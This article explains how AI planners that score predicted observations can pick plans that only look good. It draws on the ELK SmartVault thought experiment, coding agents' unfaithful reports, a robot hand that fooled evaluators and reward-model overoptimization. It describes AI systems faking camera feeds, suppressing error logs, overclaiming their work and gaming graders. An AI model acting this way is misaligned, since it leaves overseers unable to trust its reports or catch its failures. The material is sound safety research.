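# Predicted outcomes that look good but are not

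## Choosing actions by their predicted results

In planning by prediction, an AI system forecasts the results of several possible actions, scores the forecasts, and carries out the action whose forecast scored best. Often the forecast covers only what someone will observe afterwards, such as a camera picture, a test result or a written report. Because the score depends on that observation, the system can choose an action that looks good when observed but has a bad real result.

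Robots have planned this way for about a decade. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) traces the method to video-prediction models from 2016 and to Visual Foresight, a planning framework from 2017–2018. Visual Foresight predicts what a robot's camera would show after each candidate movement and scores that image against a visual goal. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), describes a current version that generates candidate actions, creates a video of what would follow from each, and evaluates the videos against an objective. The objective can come from people's opinions. Another survey, *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), covers a system that learned its scoring rule from crowd-sourced descriptions and then chose the action sequence with the highest score.

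### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the best-known example of this failure in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. In their example, which they call a simplified caricature, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (parts that move things or act on them), which in the right combination can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators, so she has an AI system operate them.

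The *predictor* is a learned model that forecasts later observations from present observations and a proposed action. In the vault, it takes the camera's video so far and a sequence of actuator commands, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system issued those commands. The *planner* is a procedure that searches over possible actions and picks the one whose predicted result scores best. The *judge*, which may be a person or a model trained on people's ratings, assigns the scores.

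The *observation channel* is everything through which the judge learns about the world. In the simplest vault this is one camera, but the term also covers logs, test results and written reports. Christiano and colleagues count a human inspector as a sensor too, because the judge sees only the inspector's write-up. The *true outcome* is what actually happens, including whatever the observation channel does not show.

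### One decision, step by step

Suppose the camera shows a man forcing the vault's door. The planner proposes a plan, perhaps several hundred commands to bolts, shutters and motors. The predictor takes the video so far and the plan, and produces a video of the next few minutes. A person watches this predicted video and rates it. The system repeats these steps with other plans, then carries out the plan whose video got the highest rating.

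Nobody could watch a video for every plan, so Christiano and colleagues train a model to predict the human ratings, and the search uses its predictions to evaluate plans. They simplify in two other ways, which they argue don't affect the problem. Their system chooses all its actions at once and observes afterwards, whereas a realistic system would act, observe and plan again. They also ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search that tries every plan, whereas a realistic system would use learned shortcuts.

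The whole decision fits in one line. Write *o* for the present observation, *a* for a plan, P(*o*, *a*) for the observation that the predictor forecasts, and J for the judge's rating. Then:

chosen plan = the *a* that maximises J(P(*o*, *a*))

The true outcome does not appear in this expression. It can affect the choice only by way of the predicted observation.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web-browsing program that already follows the same rule. A language model describes what each candidate action would do to the page. A language model then scores each description as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the scores over several runs. In the paper's worked example, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The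 program clicks "Electronics" because it has the highest score, 0.8.

### Why people would accept plans they cannot follow

Results often look easier to judge than steps. This is the argument for carrying out several hundred commands that no one understands, though doing so may seem reckless. A person who knows nothing about the vault's machinery can still see whether there is a diamond on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues write that some plans are simple enough for people to follow from start to finish and many are far too complicated, but that in both cases people can look at the predicted consequence and say whether they like it.

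Christiano and colleagues grant that people could avoid this risk by refusing to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. But they worry that the method may work very well, which would give somebody a strong incentive to use it. The owner of the vault wanted the system because she could not devise the defence herself, so limiting it to plans she can follow gives up much of what she wanted.

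WebDreamer offers some evidence about the incentive to choose actions by forecast. Using forecasts from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, it completed 23.6% of the tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of test websites, against 17.6% for an agent that chose its clicks without forecasts. On a sample of 100 tasks from live websites, it completed 37%, against 26%. An agent that visited the pages and backtracked did a little better on the test websites (26.2%), but no one can backtrack from an order submitted on a live site. Forecasting is therefore most attractive where mistakes are hardest to undo. Gu and colleagues' results show that choosing by forecast can improve results even with a fairly crude predictor. They don't show that incomprehensible plans do better, since a person can follow every click that WebDreamer makes.

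### Three plans with the same video

Now let the planner find three plans for dealing with the robber. The predictor forecasts the same video for each of them.

| Plan | Predicted observation | Human rating | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the robber out | The diamond sits on its pedestal | Good | The diamond is safe |
| Put a copy in the diamond's place | The diamond sits on its pedestal | Good | The diamond is gone and a fake sits on the pedestal |
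| Feed the camera a false picture | The diamond sits on its pedestal | Good | The diamond is gone and the pedestal is empty |

The prediction in every row is correct, because the camera would show a diamond after each plan. Looking more carefully would not help the judge. If two outcomes produce exactly the same observation and she has only that observation, she must rate them the same.

So the planner has a three-way tie, and nothing in its instructions breaks the tie in favour of the real diamond. Small differences could even count against it, since a real struggle at the door might leave the room in disorder and earn a slightly worse rating than a false picture, which can be made as tidy as the judge prefers.

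### A misleading result without an intention to deceive

The SmartVault can mislead its owner without any motive to deceive, although Christiano and colleagues come close to describing it as lying when they speak of AI systems "searching for plans to fool us". The procedure they describe is a brute-force search that goes through a list of plans, obtains a predicted video for each, obtains a rating for each video and returns the plan with the highest rating. The search maximises the rating people give the predicted video, and has no separate goal of giving the owner a false belief or protecting the diamond.

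Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, illustrates the problem with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The human raters see a diamond and reward the system, so training pushes it towards helping thieves with their photographs. The system might easily be able to stop the thief, but its training rewarded good ratings, and the photograph gets a good rating. A million training runs in which the diamond was safe and the raters were pleased would not have prevented this, because they fit "keep the diamond safe" and "make people think the diamond is safe" equally well. This version shapes the system by reward and punishment instead of having it search through forecasts, but both versions fail because they score what the raters see.

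The case is different when a system misleads its owners because their false belief serves a goal of its own that they do not share. As Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studies of this kind of deception give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Their own study, of agents that oversell their work, does neither. It compares an agent's final response with the record of what the agent did, and their definition of an overclaim "requires no inference about intent".

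Trying to find and remove a hidden goal would not fix the SmartVault, because its search has no such goal and would still return the plan with the false picture. That remedy would work if a hidden goal were the cause. The two problems can occur together, since a system with its own goals could exploit the same gap in the camera's view, and the results would look identical to the owner.

In one sense, the SmartVault contains information that it doesn't reveal. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, its predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, putting the word in quotation marks. They want to find out from it whether the diamond is still in the room, and they stress that this is a question about the outside world, not about what the AI is trying to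 do. They hope to add a component, the reporter, that answers such questions from the predictor's internal state, though a reporter may learn to say only what a person would have believed without it.

### Where the failure can enter

A plan whose predicted outcome looks good can be a bad choice for several reasons. The observation channel may leave out the fact that matters, as with the missing diamond, so that a theft and a successful defence produce the same picture. The search may cover so many plans that it finds a siren world, a bad future that looks better than any truly good one. The forecast may be wrong, so that the plan with the best predicted video leads to something else. The judge may have every relevant fact and still fail to foresee a later harm, or give it too little weight. Training on people's approval may also produce a model that has learned to favour successful-looking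 results without explicitly searching for them when it chooses.

### Logs and summaries in place of the camera

Coding agents put many software developers in a position similar to the vault owner's. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tells the developer what it has done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers rarely follow each action. The agent's report therefore often becomes the main account of the work. The developer is the judge, and the channel is the report and any logs and test results she chooses to read. The true outcome is the state of the software.

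In one case from their data, a user complained that a program could not find certain database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this would ensure they existed in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent re-examined its code and found that the routine discarded every chunk of database instructions because each one began with a comment. The agent had in fact edited the code, and its report read like a success. Nothing suggests that it had registered the fault before the user complained. The SmartVault case is different, because the predictor there must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the picture. Yang and colleagues also annotated 435 reports sampled from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

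According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and has neglected forecasting their results. A typical coding agent therefore has a channel and a judge like the vault's but no separate predictor. The Qwen Team built a predictor that forecasts what a terminal, a website or a software tool would return after a given action. During training, another model graded these forecasts, and the predictor learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grades without making it more accurate. Unlike the vault's predicted videos, these forecasts were wrong even about what the screen would show. The Qwen Team partly countered the problem by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks of correctness, which such phrases could not influence.

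The nearest match to the table of three plans is a code change that passes every test in its own repository (the store of code the agent works in) but breaks another program that depends on it. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a predictor of the agent's own observations can correctly forecast that the tests will pass, while a service outside the agent's workspace stops working. The paper keeps the SmartVault's decision rule, in which the agent obtains a forecast for each candidate change and carries out the change with the best forecast, but its predictor names the components that the change will break, wherever they are.

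On simulated systems not seen in training, this raised the accuracy of the forecasts from 0.431, for a method that only traces known dependencies, to 0.571. A score of 1 means that the predictor named every broken component and no others. The gain is real, but many errors remain. It also depended on training the predictor on true outcomes. Su and colleagues obtained these by restoring a test system to an earlier state, trying each candidate change in turn, running the affected components and recording which of them broke, which may not be possible with a vault.

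## What cameras, logs and reports leave out

The vault's owner gave three different outcomes the same rating because all three put the same picture on her screen. *Partial observability* is the general name for this condition, in which different true outcomes can produce the same observations. An *observation function*, written O, assigns to every possible outcome the observation that the judge would receive. In the vault:

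O(diamond safe) = O(copy on the pedestal) = O(false picture) = a diamond on its pedestal

No one can tell from the picture alone which outcome produced it, so the judge has to rely on what she already believes.

For AI agents, the function O usually covers a whole stretch of work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply it to an agent's full record, which includes every action and every state of its surroundings. The evaluator receives only what O returns, which is mainly the final outcome. They explain that people may lack the time or capacity to check the full record. Even if a log was kept, it doesn't affect the rating when nobody reads it.

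### The judge's estimate

A judge who cannot see the outcome can still estimate its value. She takes each outcome that might lie behind the observation, multiplies its value by the probability she gives it, and adds up the results:

judge's expected value = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | observation) × value(outcome)

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use this formula to model people who rate AI systems on incomplete evidence, such as users who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. They also prove that when training on such ratings favours a system that is not the best, that system either makes raters overestimate it or gives up real value to impress them.

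Suppose the owner sees a diamond on its pedestal. She gives 98% to "diamond safe", 1% to "copy" and 1% to "false picture", and she values these outcomes at 1, 0 and 0. Her rating is then:

0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.98

A plan that is certain to put a copy on the pedestal and a plan that is certain to keep the diamond safe both score 0.98, because her probabilities depend on the picture and both plans produce the same picture.

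Suppose the 98% comes from 1,000 ordinary plans that the owner watched and later learned the truth about. In 500 of them the pedestal ended up visibly empty, in 490 the diamond was safe, in 5 there was a copy and in 5 a false picture. When she sees a diamond, she can rule out the 500 empty cases, which leaves a safe diamond in 490 out of 500, or 98%. But the picture doesn't help her tell a real diamond from a copy. The odds between those two are 98 to 1 both before and after she looks.

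Her 98% is therefore a sound estimate for a plan drawn at random from the same population of ordinary plans. It may not hold for a plan that a search picked because its picture looked good, since such a search may turn up fakes far more often than 2% of the time.

If she knew exactly how the planner chooses, she could correct for this. A planner that breaks the three-way tie at random keeps the diamond safe a third of the time, so she would rate every such picture at 0.33. That rating is correct on average but doesn't help her pick the good plan. More generally, Lang and colleagues find no gap between apparent and true value when the judge knows the system's exact policy (its rule for choosing actions) and reasons perfectly about the environment. Such a judge could rate the policy correctly without observing anything, and they call this case unrealistic.

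Li and colleagues measure the damage as an evaluation error, which is the value a policy appears to have minus its true value. For the copy plan this is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98, and for the safe plan it is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02. The two errors differ by 1, which is what the owner loses if the system picks the copy. A worse policy can rank first only if its error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true values. Li and colleagues call this excess a "deceptive advantage", though the inequality doesn't depend on an intent to deceive.

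### A more suspicious judge

Suspicion alone doesn't break the tie between the plans. If the owner gives 50% to "diamond safe" and 25% to each of the other two possibilities, all three plans score 0.50. Suspicion can change the choice only between plans whose observations differ, and it can make that choice worse as well as better.

Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. A person rates the agent from the log. The agent can stop after the drivers or try to install CUDA. An ordinary attempt logs success or failure, but the agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, the person cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

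In their scoring, drivers alone are worth 1, drivers plus CUDA are worth 11, and drivers plus a logged CUDA failure are worth −4. A hidden failure is worse than a logged one by a penalty that can vary. Take the penalty to be 5, so that a hidden failure is worth −9. If the person gives probability *q* to a hidden failure, she values the log that mentions only the drivers at:

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−9) = 1 − 10*q*

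Hiding a failure looks better than logging it when 1 − 10*q* is greater than −4, that is, when *q* is below 50%. If her suspicion *q* is 10%, she rates the silent log at 0, which is four points more than the honest log gets and nine more than the hidden failure is worth.

She should therefore be more suspicious, but her suspicion also lowers the rating of an agent that rightly stopped after the drivers, because it leaves the same silent log. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 30% of the time. An open attempt is then worth 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, which is less than the 1 for stopping. But at a suspicion of 60%, she rates the silent log at −5, so an agent trained on her ratings will make the attempt, because stopping looks too much like hiding something. In a small simulation of the case where trying is worthwhile, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from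 hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point given by the formula. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

### The robot hand of 2017

An early case involved a simulated robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of joint work with DeepMind's safety team, describes a way to train a system without writing down its goal. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a scoring rule to these choices and practises until it scores well. It then selects new pairs for the person to compare, choosing those where its predictions are least certain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

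In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A camera image is flat, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The evaluators had to infer the depth, and they mistook the robot's hand position for a grasp.

OpenAI writes that policies like this one "trick the evaluators". People's preference for clips in which the hand seemed to have a grip was enough to cause this, because the system then practised whatever produced those clips.

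The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. They could do this because they had noticed the mistake and knew what information the picture lacked.

### Adding more sensors

The obvious remedy is to give the judge more to look at, and the white lines are a simple way to do that. A useful new sensor separates outcomes that used to look alike. If the owner puts a scale under the pedestal, the false picture no longer fools her, unless the plan also interferes with the scale. A copy of the diamond with the right weight still fools her. The copy's score even goes up, because ruling out the false picture raises her belief that the diamond is safe from 98% to 98/99, or about 99%.

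Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. First, the approach may break down when a sophisticated system carries out complex plans. Second, people could find out whether it holds up only by trying it, and the researchers want training methods that work even in the worst case. In their worst case for a human inspector, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

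The other reason is that the arrangement seems needlessly dangerous and unstable. The owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system, which is always searching for plans that get past them.

The first reason matters less to someone who only wants a method that works on today's systems. White lines, for example, solved the problem at hand even though nobody had proved they would work in the worst case. The second reason is harder to dismiss because it applies even when every sensor is working.

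### Sensors withheld from the planner

Fooling a sensor can raise a plan's score only if the score depends on that sensor's reading. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses this fact in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). In his proposal, the predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the planner's score uses only some of them. After the planner chooses a plan, people compare the forecasts. If the main camera is forecast to show a diamond and a camera withheld from the score is forecast to show an empty pedestal, the plan probably involves tampering.

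A plan that fakes only the main camera's picture gets the same score as one that fakes every sensor, because the score depends only on that picture. If faking the withheld sensors uses resources that could have made the main picture more reliable, the plan that leaves them alone scores higher. The planner therefore has no incentive to fake the withheld sensors.

An outside thief weakens the idea, because a thief may want to fool the owner and so has a reason to fake all the sensors, including those that the planner's score ignores. How much the owner can still detect depends on what the thief knows:

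- If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the faked picture will lack it, and a comparison with earlier pictures will expose the fake.
- If the thief put up a screen before the first reading, there is no true picture to compare with. Wentworth thinks that nobody can solve this case, even in principle.
- If the thief can run the vault's own predictor, he can see what it forecasts and do something else.
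- If the thief has the real diamond and can copy it perfectly, the readings may be identical whether or not he steals it. Wentworth has no solution for this case but expects that one exists.

In the last case, the predictor may never determine whether the diamond is gone, since the readings are the same either way. A commenter replied that some earlier reading must have led it to predict tampering, and that people don't know which signs to look for.

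Other readers pointed out that a screen placed well in front of the main camera may also block the withheld cameras, even though the score didn't reward blocking them. They added that the more cameras the planner has to fool, the more likely the easiest plan is to fool all of them, as a counterfeit diamond would. Withheld sensors therefore work best when they measure something different from the others, so that faking one kind of reading doesn't also fake the other.

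The check also becomes less reliable with use. If the developers keep changing the system until the mismatch disappears, they may end up with an honest system, or with one whose plans produce misleading readings on the withheld sensors too. One reader concluded that the check works about once, as a signal to shut the project down, and Wentworth agreed. Another thought the evidence would weaken gradually over several rounds, and suggested keeping further sensors in reserve.

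In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers another use for withheld sensors. People would look at the extra readings before answering the questions used to train the reporter, the component meant to say what really happened. He worries that the reporter would learn to predict the readings from all the sensors and then give the answer a person would infer from them. This might not be much harder than doing the same with one sensor, and the reporter would still miss any tampering that people couldn't detect from the full set of readings.

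### Sensors that nobody built

Christiano's post also discusses a more ambitious proposal from other researchers. Developers would install randomly chosen sensors in the vault and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They would then describe sensors they had never installed and have the model predict those readings too. Even if a plan made the installed cameras show a false picture, the predicted reading from an uninstalled microphone might reveal the deception.

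Every description in the training data came with a real sensor. A model that has an accurate representation of the vault may be able to tell which sensors exist. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, it would naturally infer that something odd has happened to the data, and it may forecast what odd data would contain. To give the intended answer, it would have to reason about a situation that never occurred, which no training example required.

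A reader replied that this failure would at least be fairly obvious, since the model might return something like static. The reader also suggested training the model on specially constructed examples to continue a sensor's readings as if the sensor were still there. That might work, but the developers could not check the answers against a sensor that doesn't exist.

Even an accurate forecast of what the hypothetical camera would have shown may be useless. If the vault's system finds and tampers with every sensor in the room, it would have tampered with that camera too, and the forecast would describe the faked picture.

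Later experiments have similar problems. The owner might ask another AI system to help her build an x-ray machine to check whether the room is really empty, but the vault's system may also have tampered with the instruments that record the result. And an AI system asked for an experiment that exposes tampering could propose one that does the tampering itself, which would produce alarming evidence even if nothing had been wrong.

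In Christiano's most extreme case, an army of tiny machines replaces everything in the room with fakes and imitates the result of almost any test. If somebody breaks a fake egg, the machines make the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. The Alignment Research Center post says such failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. That possibility is a reason not to treat these checks as a guarantee, but a much weaker reason not to use them alongside others.

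### When hiding something helps the person

An assistant can also have good reasons to limit what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. In the partially observable version, each of them may see only part of the world.

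An action interferes with observations if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by deleting or blurring parts of the first, without knowing the true state. Feeding the vault's camera a false picture is therefore interference if the system could have left the camera alone and done everything else the same. Putting a copy on the pedestal is not interference, because it changes the room itself.

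Sometimes the best assistant reveals errors. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a remote machine has logging switched off, and an installation on it succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does better to skip it and get 0. With a log, she can run it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging back on. Emmons and colleagues also prove that when the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which it does not interfere with what the person observes.

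An assistant can have good reason to hide information when it knows something the person doesn't. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which of them work with the other software on the machine. If it can't send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She no longer sees every available version, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she can tell from the shortened list which versions will work. The assistant would not need to hide anything if it could send messages freely, but Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

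Because people make mistakes, they can also do better with less information. In another example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short help page shows only which is better, so its reader expects to gain 4 by choosing it.

Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With their example setting for human error, a reader of the manual chooses wrongly about 27% of the time when the options differ by 1 and almost never when they differ by 7, and averages 3.86. A reader of the help page chooses wrongly less than 2% of the time and averages 3.93. The gain is small and depends on this model of human error, which they did not test on people.

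In one of their examples, an assistant needs to learn whether a person prefers computers built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, but both available computers use ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like the graphics kind, sees which she chooses, and uses her choice to decide which kind to book for her later. She may benefit, but the assistant has shown her something false. It would not need to do this if she could state her preference.

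They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The simulated person could see one, and for some products only the assistant could see the other. The assistant could hide products before the person chose. When it had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. With more private information, it did better by hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also kept the person from using what she knew about it. When the person chose almost at random, it was best for the assistant to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

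Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still hold accurate beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Interference makes her less certain but not systematically wrong. Unlike that person, the vault's owner has no assistant that shares her goal, and she can be systematically wrong if she applies probabilities from ordinary plans to a plan the search selected.

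A monitor that treated all hidden information as a fault would flag both the shortened CUDA list and the vault's false picture. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. That would help the person choosing a CUDA version. In the vault, though, the disclosure would be another observation, and a plan that suppressed it could score higher than one that didn't.

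## Why a wider search favours outcomes that only look good

The vault owner's 98% estimate held for ordinary plans, but it may not hold for plans that a search picks because their pictures look good. A wider search has more chances to find a plan that looks excellent for the wrong reason.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong made this argument about whole futures in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines people searching through possible future worlds, inspecting them, and bringing about the one they like best. His term "inspection criteria" covers everything the inspectors rely on: their values, the questions they ask, how they follow up a first impression, and any summaries or automated checks.

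These criteria are far simpler than a world. Suppose a world consists of a million yes-or-no facts and the inspectors learn a thousand of them. Every possible inspection report then fits 2^999,000 different worlds. The count alone doesn't prove that any of those worlds is terrible. The unexamined facts must also be able to include harm, and in a large universe they can include a great deal of it.

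A *siren world* looks irresistibly attractive on inspection but conceals terrible harm. Armstrong introduces the idea with a malicious AI that designs such a world, then removes the AI from the argument. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world will reach them, even if no one designed them.

A *marketing world* is one that ranks near the top for impressing the inspectors, by whatever means. It contains no deliberately hidden evil, but it may be terrible in other respects. Armstrong thinks marketing worlds are a more common danger than siren worlds. A siren world needs both the harm and the machinery to hide it, so he accepts that truly good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds. But a truly good world is arranged for the people who live in it, with little effort put into impressing an observer. He compares two superintelligent rulers, one with a population of independent,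 happy people and one with puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The ruler with the puppets can score higher on whatever outward scale the observer uses.

A commenter suggested calling this overfitting. Armstrong agreed that the two are close, but an overfitted model has learned random noise in its data, while this search fits the wrong target, approval. More data would reduce the noise without changing the target.

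The same commenter asked how anybody could search through possible universes. Armstrong answered that people might ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and approve or reject it. The SmartVault's owner does roughly the same thing, so the argument also applies to small cases like a plan for guarding a diamond.

### A thousand plans or ten million

Suppose the appearance scores of honest plans follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and that an honest plan is worth exactly what it appears to be worth. One plan in a million is a fake that scores 10. The planner draws N plans at random and takes the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is a fake is:

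1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

The best honest score grows much more slowly, at a rate close to the square root of 2 ln N.

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting a fake | Average best honest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.4 |
| 1 million | 63% | 4.9 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 5.3 |

Honest plans almost never score 10, so a fake wins whenever the search includes one. Widening the search from a thousand plans to ten million raises the best honest score by about 2 points, while finding a fake goes from unlikely to almost certain.

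How many plans to search depends on how bad a fake is. The average result is best with about 2,600 plans if a fake is worth −100, and with about 54,000 if it is worth 0.

The example also depends on the fakes scoring 10. If they scored 4, a fake would usually have the highest score in a search of a thousand plans that contained one, but the best honest plan among ten million would normally score higher. A wider search favours fakes only when they make up most of the plans at the very top of the scale.

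### The optimizer's curse

Selection inflates scores even when there are no fakes. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated.

If three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values are one unit apart, their 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22. In that case the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time.

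Their remedy is to discount each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If true values and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, and the errors average zero, the discount is:

expected true value = average value + (score − average value) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Suppose the average true value is 0 and the variances of the true values and the errors are both 1, so that on average half of any score is real. The best score among 1,000 plans is then about 4.6, with an expected true value of 2.3. Among ten million plans, the best score is about 7.5, with an expected true value of 3.75. The wider search increases the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value, but it also increases the true value. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winning score, but not in itself a reason to search less.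 Discounting the scores to correct for error doesn't change the choice here, because it shrinks every score in the same proportion. It can reorder the plans only if some scores are noisier than others.

### The tail of the error

A wider search stops helping when very large errors are much more common than very large true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

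Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. The error then exceeds 10 in one plan in a thousand, while V exceeds 10 in about one in 10^23. A plan that scores above 10 almost certainly does so because of a large error, and its true value is, on average, close to that of a plan picked at random.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for errors that are independent of true value. As the planner raises the score it requires, the expected true value of what it accepts falls to the overall average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit.

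They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, and measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. Suppose that, with the 1/*x*³ error, the original model produces an output with an error above a million once in 10^18 tries, and the trained model does so once in 100,000. The average score rises by at least 10, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The true value hardly changes, because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are what they would have been anyway.

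Real scoring models may not be this bad. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that would earn extreme scores and found only modest gains. But they could not search every possible text, and they doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

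A wider search can favour plans that only look good even without heavy-tailed errors, if the errors depend on the plans' true values. In a counterexample based on theirs, true values are standard normal, and the judge scores every plan exactly except those worth between −1 and 1, which get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. No plan's score is biased, but almost every very high score belongs to one of these middling plans, because large errors are far more common than outstanding plans.

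### Does looking better make an outcome worse?

One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that it does not show that the best-looking world is a bad choice. The best-looking world is probably not the best one, but that doesn't mean it is worse than average. If appearance and quality are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, choosing the best-looking one is no worse, on average, than choosing at random.

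If errors are independent, the mathematics supports the commenter. A better plan is always at least as likely as a worse one to exceed a given score, so the plans that exceed it are on average at least as good as plans in general. Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate this advantage, but they cannot make selection worse than a random draw. That can happen only if high scores go with low quality.

Another commenter argued that this should be expected near the top of the scale. In general, worlds that seem better are better. But among worlds that already look very good, real improvements become increasingly hard to find, while exploiting a bias in human judgment stays about as easy. A search for worlds that look even better will therefore exploit the bias more and more. Someone else doubted that such trade-offs are the rule, because a world that gives people one thing they asked for may well give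 them others too.

The effect of a wider search therefore depends on whether the easiest way for the highest-scoring plans to look even better is to be better or to give up some quality for appearance. In the vault, a false picture can be tidier than the room after a real struggle, so giving up quality can improve appearance. For a program that must sort a list correctly, appearance and quality may hardly differ if the test is thorough.

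The first commenter also noted that Armstrong's alternative, picking at random among acceptable worlds, might implicitly assume that the draw favours plausible worlds. Such a draw would favour worlds that people would act to bring about, so much of the selection would already reflect human values. A random draw from all worlds that pass inspection would not have this advantage.

### What experiments with reward models found

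Researchers can measure this in language models because developers often use *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, used the smaller models to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

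The gold score first rose and then fell as selection became harder. For best-of-N it followed this curve:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here *d*² is the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. More training comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at the same distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

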